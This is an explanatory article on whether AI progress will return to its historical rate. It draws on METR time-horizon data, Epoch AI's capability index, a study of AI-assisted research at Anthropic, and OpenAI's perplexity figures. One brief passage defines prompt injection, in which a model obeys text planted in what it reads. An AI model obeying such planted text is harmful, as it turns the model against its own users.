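# Will AI progress return to its historical rate, and what sustains or stalls it?

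## What would it mean for AI progress to return to its historical rate?

AI progress is the increase in what artificial intelligence systems can do. People usually track it at the frontier, meaning the most capable models at a given date. Today's frontier models learn patterns from enormous collections of text, code and images, and can then converse, write software or solve problems in many fields. Their abilities have grown at a fairly regular pace for years, and on several measures that pace increased after about April 2024. Some observers expect progress to return to its earlier rate while developers absorb the recent gains and fix the problems that came with them. Others expect it to accelerate further because AI systems now help build their successors.

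The historical rate of AI progress is its pace on some measure over some past period. Anyone who asks whether progress will return to that rate has to specify both, because different choices can give opposite answers.

### What goes into a model

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific review guided by more than 100 experts, estimates that the largest training runs probably use more than 10^26 operations.

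Algorithmic efficiency is how little training compute a developer needs to reach a fixed level of performance, and it rises as methods and data improve. *The least understood driver of AI progress*, published by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in the field, gives the example of gpt-oss-20b, a small model that took the same amount of training compute as the much older GPT-3 but does substantially better on MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam.

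Effective compute is training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. If a developer trains its next model with three times the compute, and better methods halve the compute needed for any given result, effective compute rises sixfold. The formula is a simplification, since efficiency gains can depend on scale. Epoch AI cites experiments in which the transformer, the design behind nearly all current frontier models, had a 6.3-fold efficiency advantage over an older design at 10^15 operations and a 26-fold advantage at 3 × 10^16. If that pattern holds for much larger models, slower growth in compute would also reduce measured efficiency gains.

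Reasoning models arrived in the same period that progress sped up, so they matter a good deal to the dispute. These models work through intermediate steps before answering, which uses more compute per answer. Bengio and colleagues illustrate the difference with a riddle about something that is dark in the morning light, lives up high until it is ground, and sits dry until it is drowned. A model without reasoning answered "sugar cube", while a reasoning model tested a pencil, coffee beans and a candle against the clues and settled on the coffee bean.

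### How to measure what comes out

Developers test models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with scores. According to Epoch AI's *Interpreting ECI*, models tend to reach the top of a benchmark within one to three years, so a single benchmark is poorly suited to measuring a long trend. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) instead combines results from Epoch AI's collection of 41 benchmarks into one score per model. Two models that never took the same benchmark can be compared through a third that shares a benchmark with each. These overlaps also show which benchmarks are harder, and success on the harder ones earns a higher score.

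Epoch AI arbitrarily set Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so only differences and slopes are meaningful. A gain of 10 points should in theory be as impressive from 140 to 150 as from 100 to 110, so a steeper line on the chart means faster progress. The index also has the weaknesses of the benchmarks it combines, mainly that developers can tune their models to do well on particular tests. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, keeps its own version, the AECI, with its own choice of benchmarks, so a point on one index need not equal a point on the other.

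The other common measure is the time horizon, from METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines it as the length of task at which a model should succeed at a stated rate, usually 50% or 80%, where length is the time a human expert needs. It measures task difficulty, not how long the model itself works. METR gives the example of GPT-5, which has a 50% horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

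Individual horizon estimates are not very reliable. METR (2026) estimated a horizon of about 4 hours 49 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, with a 95% confidence interval from under 2 hours to over 20. METR also considers any value above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. Most of those tasks come from software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and horizons in other areas can be far shorter. They are 40 to 100 times shorter for using a computer by sight, and about two minutes for one model making coffee in the real world. The slope over several years is more reliable, because it spans such a wide range of task lengths that an error of a factor of two barely changes it.

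That slope appears on a logarithmic chart, where each equal step up the axis multiplies the quantity by the same number, as in 1, 2, 4 and 8 hours. Steady exponential growth, such as a horizon that doubles every seven months, appears as a straight line, and a shorter doubling time makes the line steeper. The ECI doesn't need a logarithmic axis. When Epoch AI launched the index, a gain of 5 points corresponded roughly to one doubling of METR's horizon, so steady gains in points already represent exponential growth in the horizon.

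AI's time horizon would therefore still grow exponentially if progress returned to its historical rate. If the horizon starts at 16 hours and doubles about every seven months, METR's long-run pace, it reaches 256 hours after 28 months, or about a month and a half of working time. If it doubles every four months instead, it reaches 2,048 hours over the same period, which is roughly a working year and eight times as long.

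### Recovery from a slump, or a fall from a burst

A return to the historical rate could mean that progress speeds up after a slump or slows down after a burst. The absorption view predicts a slowdown after a burst, though the rate could fall below its old level while developers repair faults, and then recover.

Even if progress returned fully to its old rate, models would keep the gains from the faster period. Suppose horizons double every seven months, then every three and a half months for two years, then every seven months again. From then on, they would be about eleven times longer than if they had doubled every seven months throughout.

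Whether there was a burst of progress depends partly on the curve an analyst fits. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* compares several. One is a single straight line, which implies that the rate never changed and there is no burst to return from. Another gives reasoning models a separate line, which allows both a jump and a new slope. If the curve fitted to the index is exponential, the rate keeps rising, and "the historical rate" is just the rate on some earlier date. A curve that flattens is harder to test, because a plateau could be close without showing in the trend. METR points out that the early part of such a curve looks like an exponential, so small differences in the data imply very different ceilings.

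Whether progress has returned to its historical rate depends on the baseline as much as on the current pace. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published in November, presents the results of a METR team's 11-week study of the company from August to October. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports the study's central estimate that, on the AECI, Anthropic's models have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the figure ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and drops to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. Counting unreleased models raises it. Zvi argues in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that progress is accelerating, but concedes that someone who looks only at public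 models could see a single jump and an otherwise unchanged pace.

According to Infobae, METR also warned that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make later growth look fast by comparison. METR's main comparison period, March 2024 to October 2025, falls almost entirely within what others count as the burst. If Anthropic's pace halved tomorrow, an analyst using METR's baseline could conclude that progress had returned to its historical rate, while one using a baseline that starts in 2019 could conclude that the burst was continuing.

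### The case for absorption

No single author seems to argue the absorption view from end to end. Put together from its parts, it runs as follows.

1. The recent burst came from gains that developers can make only once. Training for reasoning began as a small share of total compute, so developers could multiply it quickly without a much larger budget. Once it takes a large share, it can grow only as fast as the budget does. To establish this, one would need a breakdown of the gains since 2024 by cause, and Epoch AI finds too little public data on compute after the initial training stage to work out even a growth trend. Epoch AI suspects that better data explains much of the past year's improvement, and it is not obvious that better data is a gain of the one-time kind.

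2. Wider use exposes faults faster than developers fix them. The standard example is prompt injection, in which a model obeys text planted in the material it reads as if its user had written it. Raw counts of incidents will not settle this premise, since they rise with use even when models get safer. The useful evidence would be failure rates for a fixed amount and kind of use, together with the time that repairs take.

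3. Repairs take effort and delay deployment. Here the record should contain postponed releases with stated reasons, and staff or compute that developers moved from building new capabilities to fixing old ones.

4. So the rate of progress falls back.

The last step of the argument needs further assumptions. A developer can hold back a release and keep training the next model, in which case users see a pause while capability keeps rising inside the company. The conclusion follows only if whatever delays deployment also delays research, and the slope flattens even when unreleased models are counted. The premises also don't explain why progress should stop slowing once it reaches the old rate. That requires compute and algorithmic efficiency to keep growing at about their former pace.

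### The case for acceleration

1. AI assistance raises the rate of research. Uplift, the gain in a person's productivity, is easily confused with acceleration, a rise in the rate of progress itself. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, works from that figure to an uplift of more than twofold per researcher, on the assumption that the new code is as good and as concise as the old, and notes that colleagues disagree with him. Anthropic's employees guessed at up to twelvefold in informal polls, which METR treats as very weak evidence. The company's measured pace roughly doubled. The premise needs a rise in that pace which growth in compute cannot explain, and some way to attribute it to AI. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, agrees that AI is speeding up the company's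 research but, in a statement that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces, finds it hard to say by exactly how much.

2. No bottleneck binds soon. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* reports that METR saw no evidence of a significant one. METR's horizon for that finding was 12 months, and it professed little confidence in it, having changed its mind several times during the work. Outsiders cannot easily check, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Better support would come from large experiments in which efficiency keeps improving while training compute stays flat.

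3. So the rate rises again. One rise is not enough for this. If assistants double the speed of research and then stop improving it, that too is a gain that developers make once, and progress continues at a higher but constant rate. The argument needs each generation of models to raise the rate further, and that would appear as a series of increases in slope.

The two cases conflict less often than their advocates suggest, since faults could slow companies' releases in the same year that AI assistance speeds up development. The main disagreement is whether the limits on research tighten faster than AI assistance can loosen them.

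### Absorption by developers and by the economy

"Absorption" also covers the slower process of firms and households outside the laboratories learning to use existing AI. The National's *An AI slowdown could be exactly what businesses need* (2026) argues that most businesses are far from fully using the AI they already have, and compares them with factories that had electricity long before anyone redesigned them around distributed electric motors. This kind of lag can persist at any rate of technical progress.

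AI progress can also look slower than it is because people get used to its successes. In a September 2025 Marginal Revolution post, *How to think about AI progress*, the economist Tyler Cowen divided AI's work into easy and hard projects. Models finish the easy projects early, and their answers then have little room to improve. For example, the number of r's in "strawberry" will be the same in ten years. Hard projects, such as those in the biosciences, advance steadily but take years to affect daily life, partly because clinical trials and drug approvals are slow. Cowen wrote that progress "swallows up and renders ordinary some of its more visible successes". He expected people to complain of a slowdown and mostly to be wrong, so his remark supports the view that people stop noticing progress, but not the view that the underlying rate has fallen.

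The pace of the economy could still affect AI research through funding. Bengio and colleagues warn that if large investments fail to produce revenue, companies may sharply cut their spending on compute, and capability gains would then depend more on better algorithms.

### The range of outcomes to 2030

Bengio and colleagues think AI progress by 2030 could plausibly range from a plateau to a rapid acceleration, and find little agreement among experts about which outcome is most likely. They describe four scenarios from the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, each with a precedent from another technology.

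| Progress to 2030 | AI systems in 2030 | Precedent |
|---|---|---|
| Stalls | Do hours of human work quickly, but unreliably and with much human support | Passenger aircraft speed, which climbed from 1930 to 1960 and levelled off at about 500 knots |
| Slows | Useful assistants that cannot robustly learn new skills | Antibiotic discovery, which slowed after its golden era of the 1940s to 1960s |
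| Continues | Expert collaborators that complete many month-long digital tasks | Moore's law, with chip power doubling about every two years for five decades |
| Accelerates | Match or surpass people at cognitive work | DNA sequencing, which improved faster than exponentially from 2000 to 2020 |

The row of this table that fits a return to the historical rate depends on the baseline. Compared with the faster progress since 2024, a return belongs under "slows". But Bengio and colleagues project the current rate forward as a doubling of the time horizon every seven months, which is the older long-run trend, so by that measure a return would count as "continues".

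Their report also gives results from a pilot study in which forecasters estimated the chance that, within the next few years, AI would make as much progress in two years as it did in 2018–2024, triple the earlier rate. The median was 20% among specialists in AI forecasting and 8% among superforecasters, who are generalists with strong forecasting records. Those estimates predate METR's finding of a near doubling at Anthropic, which covers one company and relies on that company's own index.

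## Has the pace of AI progress changed since 2019?

AI progress sped up in 2024 on both measures with long records, METR's time horizon and the Epoch Capabilities Index. The horizon series starts in 2019 and the index in 2022. The table gives the main estimates of each rate.

| Measure | Period | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR 50% time horizon | 2019–2025 | About 7 months | About 3.3-fold |
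| METR 50% time horizon | Since 2023 | 131 days | About 7-fold |
| METR 50% time horizon | Since 2024 | 89 days | About 17-fold |
| ECI, best score | Before April 2024 | n/a | About 8 points |
| ECI, best score | After April 2024 | n/a | About 15 points |
| ECI, best model without reasoning | From March 2023 | n/a | 6 points |
| ECI, best reasoning model | Since September 2024 | n/a | 14 points |

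The METR figures come from the January 2026 update of its task set. The periods overlap, so the 131-day figure averages the slower progress of 2023 with the faster progress that followed. Epoch AI dates the change in the index to April 2024 and finds growth 90% faster afterwards. If growth after the change is about 15 points a year, growth before it was about 8. The last two rows come from a later calculation, in which Epoch AI draws separate lines for models with and without reasoning.

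The size of the change is less certain than its direction. A doubling every 89 days is about 2.4 times as fast as one every seven months. But Epoch AI analyzed METR's series and found a speed-up of only 40%, starting in October 2024, which would shorten a seven-month doubling to five months.

### The slow year after GPT-4

The slower rate on the index is due in large part to a single year. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, and Epoch AI found that it topped the index for roughly a year. The longest lead since then, by OpenAI's early reasoning model o1, lasted a little over three months.

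Epoch AI's scores barely rose that year. GPT-4 scored 126.2 in March 2023, and the best model in February 2024, Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus, scored 126.5. Over the next twelve months, the best score for a model without reasoning rose to 137.6. A line through the two years rises by about 6 points a year, but nearly all of the gain, about 11 points, came in the second year.

Progress picked up before reasoning models arrived, which complicates the usual explanation that they caused the speed-up. OpenAI released the first reasoning model in September 2024. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which isn't a reasoning model, had already reached 130 that June, a gain of 3.5 points in under four months. Models without reasoning also kept improving quickly for some time after the first reasoning model came out.

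Progress may also have been fast in the year before GPT-4. The June 2023 version of GPT-3.5 Turbo scores about 113. If the original GPT-3.5 of March 2022 was about as good, the best score rose by 13 points in the year up to GPT-4, which is close to the rate since 2024. In that case, AI progress never held for long at the "earlier rate" of 8 points, which is the average of one big jump and one flat year.

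### Epoch AI's test of eight curves

The most careful attempt to settle whether progress has accelerated is an April 2026 study by Epoch AI. Its researchers fitted eight candidate curves to each of four measures of capability, then checked how well each curve predicted results for models not used to fit it.

Two of the measures were the ECI and the logarithm of METR's 50% horizon. The researchers built the other two, one from questions in several mathematics benchmarks and the other from WeirdML V2, a benchmark of unusual machine-learning problems that models solve by writing code.

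The researchers put models that had answered different mathematics questions on one scale by assuming that model *i* answers question *j* correctly with probability σ(*a*ⱼ(*θ*ᵢ − *b*ⱼ)). *θ* is the model's ability, *b* is the question's difficulty, and *a* measures how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. The function σ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. A model whose ability equals the question's difficulty has a 50% chance of answering correctly, and if *a* is 1, a model whose ability is two units higher than the difficulty has an 88% chance. The researchers then found the abilities and difficulties that best matched the actual answers. For WeirdML V2, they first adjusted the scores because a model can get some answers right by guessing and no model can get a perfect score on every problem.

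The eight candidates were the single straight line, the separate lines for reasoning and other models, a line that can bend once at whichever date fits best, the exponential, three other curves that bend upwards (log-augmented, quadratic and power-law), and a hyperbola. The hyperbola rises so steeply that it reaches infinity on a particular date. METR's horizons were already in logarithms, so an exponential fit to them means that the doubling time keeps shrinking.

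A flexible curve can nearly always be made to fit past data closely, so the researchers scored the curves on how well they predicted later data. For the ECI, they fitted each curve to models released up to June 2024 and compared its forecast with later results. They then repeated this, adding one model at a time, until they ran out of data. They had decided beforehand to judge the curves mainly by their errors over the following six months. Their broad conclusions held across four ways of preparing the data, one of which stops a higher number of releases from looking like faster progress.

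Epoch AI found strong evidence that progress had sped up on three of the four measures. The pair of separate lines predicted best overall. Reasoning models started with a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as other models. However, several of the upward-bending curves did nearly as well on individual measures, so the researchers could not determine a growth rate. They tested the rankings by dropping one data point or one stretch of dates at a time. They describe this check as approximate.

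The winning pair of lines benefits from hindsight, which this kind of testing cannot remove. The researchers chose to group reasoning models separately after they knew that those models had mattered. In June 2024 a forecaster had no reasoning models to examine, and so no reason to draw a second line for them. Epoch AI also concedes that the grouping is untidy, because three things changed within a few months of each other: developers began using more compute per answer, models began writing out their reasoning, and developers relied more on reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for outputs that pass some check.

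The two lines imply that the rate rose once, while an exponential implies that it is still rising. The difference matters for the years ahead, but over six months the two can give very similar forecasts. The result also only partly supports the absorption view. A sudden jump fits a one-time gain well, but a slope that stays two to three times as steep needs further explanation.

WeirdML V2 was the exception. A single straight line fitted its data best, with no sign of acceleration. Epoch AI suggests one possible reason is that developers have not aimed their recent reinforcement learning at this kind of work, in which models get only five attempts at each problem and no outside tools. There may also be too little data to detect an acceleration, since the series covers only about one year before reasoning models.

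If the first explanation is right, the speed-up may apply to fewer kinds of tasks than it appears to. The three measures that accelerated focus heavily on programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers. That makes those subjects easy to use in reinforcement learning, and companies have deliberately worked on them. Epoch AI warns that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are harder to check.

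### A projection from February 2025

Projections based on METR's three doubling times diverge quickly, even though the times sound fairly similar. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released on 24 February 2025, had a 50% horizon of 60 minutes in METR's January 2026 figures. The next table projects that horizon 346 days ahead, to 5 February 2026, the day Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6. The number of doublings in each projection is 346 divided by the doubling time in days.

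| Doubling time | Doublings in 346 days | Projected horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 207 days (about 7 months) | 1.7 | About 3 hours |
| 131 days | 2.6 | About 6 hours |
| 89 days | 3.9 | About 15 hours |

METR estimates Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours. Growth from 60 minutes to 12 hours in 346 days means the horizon doubled every 97 days, which is closest to the post-2024 rate. This is a fair test of that rate because METR published the doubling times a week before the model came out.

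In March 2026 METR corrected its method, which lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%. The 12-hour figure includes that correction, but some articles still quote about 14 hours for the same model. The starting value of 60 minutes predates the correction. If that starting value were 10% too high, the fastest projection would drop to about 13 hours, even closer to the 12-hour result.

One model's result isn't enough to determine the current pace, though. An interval proportionally as wide as METR's for Claude Opus 4.5 would run from about 5 to 50 hours, which would rule out the old seven-month pace but be consistent with both of the faster ones.

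### Was Claude Mythos Preview a new acceleration?

Two months after Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model strikingly good at hacking into computer systems. It prompted speculation that progress had sped up a second time. Benjamin Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, found that the evidence for this depended on the index used. On Anthropic's own version of the ECI, Mythos Preview looked like about six months of progress in two. Outsiders who converted its result to Epoch AI's scale got about 161, which is roughly on the existing trend and probably a slight overestimate.

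Todd's best guess was that Anthropic's index contains more coding and agentic tasks, in which a model carries out many steps by itself, while Epoch AI's index depends more on mathematics at the top end. A reader replied that both results came from the same Anthropic data, and that the conversion let people compare Mythos Preview with other companies' models. The reader's point suggests a simpler explanation, which is that Anthropic may have been catching up. In November 2025 its best model, Claude Opus 4.5, was about 3 points behind Google's Gemini 3 Pro on the public index, and a company that starts behind can improve unusually fast for a while without speeding up the frontier.

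Todd considered four explanations for the jump:

1. It could be a fluke, or Anthropic catching up after a period of lagging behind.
2. Anthropic might have increased training compute by an unusually large amount. Mythos Preview cost about five times as much to use, which suggests a model about five times as large. A step of that size brings later gains forward, and the company could not keep repeating it.
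3. The model might have learned general skills of planning and correcting errors. A system that can handle tasks lasting several weeks might then need little more to handle tasks lasting several months, and horizons would grow faster than exponentially.
4. AI might have made Anthropic's researchers so productive that they could work three times as fast.

He thought the first two explanations were the most plausible but ruled none out. He argued against the fourth because he estimated that the help researchers got from models available before Mythos Preview had raised the overall rate of progress only about 1.2-fold, far short of threefold. Another reader objected to the third explanation by comparing models to junior programmers, who can learn to deliver features that take weeks but still be unable to plan and lead a project that takes years.

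Todd also used Anthropic's index, which METR's results had tracked fairly closely, to forecast that Mythos Preview would have an 80% horizon of around 6 hours. When METR added an early version of the model to its chart in May 2026, the figure was about 3 hours 6 minutes, about half his forecast.

Even so, Mythos Preview's 80% horizon of 3 hours was a big step. It was roughly triple the figure of about 1 hour that Todd gave Claude Opus 4.6, which came out two months earlier. If the 80% horizon doubles every 89 days, tripling should take nearly five months. Mythos Preview therefore beat the post-2024 rate on this measure, though by less than Todd expected. However, the comparison starts from a low point, because he judged Opus 4.6 to be on trend or slightly below it at 80%.

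The 50% horizon could not be measured precisely enough to settle the question. Todd's method gave an estimate of about 40 hours, but the longest task in METR's set takes 30 hours. METR reported only "at least 16 hours", the limit of its reliable range.

### The public index in 2026

Another of Todd's tests was whether the next one or two major models would also beat the trend on the ECI, and they did so only slightly. Extending the trend of 14 points a year from GPT-5's score of 150 in August 2025 gives about 160 for late April 2026 and just under 162 for early June. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro scored 161.7 in April, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 162.5 in June. The 90% interval on each score extends about 3 points either way, so neither result is evidence of a new rate.

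The pace of progress in the first half of 2026 was much the same as in the year before. The best score rose by 7.4 points between December 2025 and June 2026, or about 15 points a year. On 5 November, Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* still put the rate since the first reasoning models at 14 points a year.

The latest record fits that line less well. Epoch AI's *GPT-5 mini*, a page that compares that older model with its rivals, gives 173 as the best ECI score of any model. If the record dates from 9 November 2026, when Anthropic announced Claude Fable 5.2 (Online Tech Tips, *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2*, 2026), the best score would have risen by more than 10 points in the five months after Claude Fable 5, a rate of about 25 points a year. It would also be about 5 points above the line from GPT-5, or four or five months ahead of it. The record may instead belong to a rival such as Google's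 Gemini Neon or OpenAI's Astra 6.2, both of which Zvi discussed in his Thanksgiving post. If it dates from the end of November, the rate would be about 22 points a year.

This could be the start of a second acceleration, which would fit METR's finding that Anthropic's pace nearly doubled on the company's own index. But the evidence is a single score. The scores at the start and end of the period each have an error of 3 points, so the actual gain since June could be close to the 6 points that the old trend predicts.

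The abilities of the best models are also getting harder to measure. These models now score 100% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, and 99% and 96% on two generations of ARC-AGI, which consists of abstract puzzles. Once the leading model answers every question correctly, a benchmark cannot show how much better the next one is. Epoch AI notes that some benchmarks distinguish between models over a wider range of ability than others, and the newest scores must depend increasingly on those benchmarks. A few more results could move the record by a point or two in either direction.

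### OpenAI's perplexity figures

In November 2026 OpenAI published evidence about pretraining that doesn't depend on benchmarks. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of building a model, in which the model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) across an enormous collection of text. Developers then use reinforcement learning and other methods to turn the resulting base model into a useful assistant or a reasoning model.

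Perplexity measures how well a base model predicts text that it did not train on. Log-perplexity is the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next, so lower is better. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, reports log-perplexities on OpenAI's internal code of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a recent model. If these are natural logarithms, the typical probability for the correct token rose from 37% to 40% and then to 47%.

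Zvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reads OpenAI's chart as showing little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years apart. Scores began to improve again with GPT-5.3 in early 2026, and the gain from GPT-5.2 to GPT-6.2 was very large. On that reading, most of the improvement since GPT-4 happened within about a year, and it was nearly twice as large as the step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. Pachocki describes "a steep acceleration in 2026", which he attributes mostly to long-term research and investment in compute, and to a smaller extent to automation.

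These figures support both sides of the argument about absorption. They suggest that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from what it did after pretraining, as one would expect if reasoning gave developers a large, one-time gain. But pretraining then started to contribute again, around the time that gain should have been running out. Progress might even have shifted from one source to the other in early 2026 without interrupting the ECI's steady rise. The perplexity series can't confirm this, because reasoning doesn't lower a model's perplexity, however much it improves the answers.

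Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford who writes about AI trends, suspects that the shape of the chart is an artefact of measurement. Zvi thinks that unlikely but possible, and notes that OpenAI admits to having a small amount of test data. OpenAI also changed how it divides text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. If the new tokens are longer on average, each one is harder to predict, and a better model could get the same score as its predecessor. That could make the flat years look flatter than they were, but it would not explain the drop in 2026 unless OpenAI changed its tokens again.

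The practical meaning of a lower score is also unclear. Pachocki says the model at 0.76 began to solve open problems in mathematics, and he expects further major new abilities at around 0.68 to 0.70. Zvi points out that the models were improving in many ways at once, so the timing does not prove that better prediction enabled them to solve those problems. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* reports a related caution from Google DeepMind researchers that a low score does not prove accuracy.

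Comparisons between companies are possible only in special cases. Microsoft tested its MAI-2 Base model on OpenAI's text, with the same tokens, and got 0.819, which it considers close to the score of GPT-5.6 Sol's base model. Future trends will also be hard to interpret. Some text is inherently unpredictable, so the score has an unknown floor above zero. The curve will flatten as models approach that floor, even though Pachocki expects each small gain to bring a larger improvement in ability.

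### The slowdown that some expected in 2026

After METR's January update, some observers expected the fast doublings to end soon. They relied on the first premise of the absorption view, that developers could expand reinforcement learning quickly only while it used a small share of total compute. In one version, the time horizon returns to doubling every seven months by the end of 2026. In another, progress starts to slow in 2026 but doesn't fully return to the old pace until 2027.

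METR's current tasks cannot test the first version. Starting from 12 hours in February 2026, the horizon would reach about 33 hours by early December if it doubled every seven months, or about 127 hours if it doubled every 89 days. Both are longer than the longest task in the set. The spring measurements give little evidence of a slowdown. Mythos Preview's 80% horizon was three times that of Opus 4.6, and its 50% horizon was at least 16 hours, compared with a little under 15 expected at the seven-month pace. That last difference means very little given METR's margins of error.

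The public index is a better test. Its best score in December 2025 was 155. At the earlier rate of about 8 points a year, the best score would reach 163 by December 2026, and at the post-2024 rate it would reach 169. Claude Fable 5 came within a point of 163 in June, and the record is already 173. Even a gradual slowdown during the year should have left the best score between 163 and 169.

On this measure, the return to the old rate had not begun by November 2026. The argument about reinforcement learning could still be correct, because better pretraining may have made up for the gains that reinforcement learning stopped providing. The slower version, with a full return in 2027, is still possible, but METR would need tasks that take people well over 100 hours to detect it in the time horizon.

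## Has AI progress stalled and recovered before?

Since the pace of AI progress rose in 2024, commentators have twice concluded that it was stalling, first in November 2024 and again in the second half of 2025. The Epoch Capabilities Index shows no slowdown in either period. Its one flat stretch came earlier, in the year after GPT-4, when most of the industry expected rapid progress to continue.

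### The "wall" of late 2024

In November 2024, Reuters, Bloomberg and The Information, a technology news site, reported that leading developers were getting disappointing results from larger training runs. TIME's *Is AI Progress Slowing Down?* recounted that Orion, an unreleased OpenAI model, had failed to meet expectations in internal tests. Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder who had done much to popularise ever-larger training runs, told Reuters that the benefits of scaling up these runs had levelled off.

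Some people welcomed the prospect of a pause. In a column in the Taipei Times, Parmy Olson of Bloomberg Opinion argued that AI was following an S-curve, in which progress starts slowly, rises rapidly and then slows again. She cited passenger planes, which have become much safer and cheaper to run since the 1960s but hardly any faster. She said a plateau would give companies "breathing room" to redesign their work around existing models, and give regulators time to write better rules. This is close to the absorption view, although Olson didn't claim that adapting would itself slow research. Platformer's *AI companies hit a scaling wall* also described a benefit in letting society adapt, but warned that this might be wishful thinking.

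AI progress continued despite predictions of a pause. OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024 and announced a stronger one, o3, in December. TIME's *Why AI Progress Is Increasingly Invisible* describes their results on a set of very hard science questions. The best model in June 2023 barely beat chance, o1 beat human experts, and o3 improved on o1 while several major newspapers were running headlines about a slowdown.

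Models without reasoning were also improving quickly on the index in those months. Nobody could have checked this at the time, because Epoch AI calibrated the index with GPT-5, which came out in August 2025.

The press reports were probably right about pretraining, though. Zvi reads OpenAI's perplexity chart as showing that the company's base models improved little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. Commentators mistook a problem with one source of progress for a slowdown in progress overall.

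In December 2024, the computer scientists Narayanan, Ströbl and Kapoor argued in their essay *Is AI progress slowing down?* that it was premature to say larger models had stopped helping. They accepted that developers had trained larger models without releasing them, but the training runs might have suffered technical failures, the models might have improved too little to impress customers, or developers might still have been refining them.

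They also advised readers not to defer to insiders. Sutskever had reason to promote large training runs while OpenAI needed money, and to play them down once he ran a start-up with much less money. The same suspicion applies to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, who posted "There is no wall" that November, although the index supports his claim.

Narayanan and colleagues expected rapid but uneven gains from letting models compute for longer. At the time, reasoning models were poor agents. On a benchmark in which agents reproduce the code behind research papers, the best agent scored 38% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 24% with o1-mini, a reasoning model. Narayanan and colleagues suspected fixable causes, such as prompts written for other models and a lack of training with tools. The need to check answers is a harder limit to fix. In their experiments, a model generated solutions until a checker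 accepted one. If the checker was slightly unreliable, results on many coding tasks peaked after about 10 attempts and then got worse. The need for reliable checking would help explain why the later acceleration was clearest in mathematics and programming, where checking is easiest.

### Why forecasters lost confidence in 2025

Reasoning models made many people expect artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do essentially all the intellectual work people do, within a few years. By late 2025 the mood had reversed. Rob Wiblin, a podcast host at the careers charity 80,000 Hours, explained why in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2025?*, recorded in January 2026.

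Reasoning didn't carry over to other kinds of work as well as people had hoped. Learning to solve mathematics and coding problems didn't enable models to book a flight or organise an event. They also didn't learn on the job as a new employee does. AI research involves much more than software engineering, so better coding assistants might speed it up only modestly.

There was no measured slowdown in the months when people were most pessimistic about AI progress. The launch of GPT-5 in August added to the pessimism, and Wilkins wrote in *Long Way to The Top* that progress was slowing to a crawl, citing the longtime critic Gary Marcus. But GPT-5 was in line with the faster trend since 2024, and the index kept rising at about the same rate until December.

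Many forecasters, however, had a better argument for a slowdown than disappointment with GPT-5. They thought the gains from reasoning were real but that developers could not repeat them. That slowdown would appear in 2026 or later, so the index for 2025 cannot rule it out.

### Ord's argument about thinking time

Wiblin relied mainly on the work of the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord. In *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling*, Ord tried to separate two benefits of turning an ordinary model into a reasoning model. Reinforcement learning might make the model better at answering in a given number of tokens. It also teaches the model to make good use of far more tokens, which is what "longer thinking" means in practice.

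Ord compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a reasoning model, with the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which he assumed was its base model. He plotted the reasoning model's scores against the number of tokens it used and extended the trend line to the smaller number of tokens the base model used. The gap between the line and the base model's actual score is the gain from training alone, and the rest of the improvement came from longer answers.

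| Benchmark | Gain at equal length (points) | Gain from longer answers (points) | Share from longer answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH level 5 (competition problems) | 6 | 28 | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate science) | 9 | 15 | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME (competition problems) | 4 | 45 | 92% |

Wiblin summarises this as "more than two-thirds" of the improvement. That is true of both mathematics benchmarks and the average of all three benchmarks, but not of the science questions.

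The source of the gain matters because each further gain of the same size multiplies the cost. On MATH, the reasoning model used up to 30 times as many tokens as the base model, and its developer pays for them with every question. Scores rise with the logarithm of the number of tokens, so if multiplying the tokens by 30 adds 28 points, adding another 28 would take 900 times as many as the base model used. Developers could afford the first increase because they started from almost no thinking time. Wiblin argues that the world doesn't have enough chips to repeat it for ordinary use.

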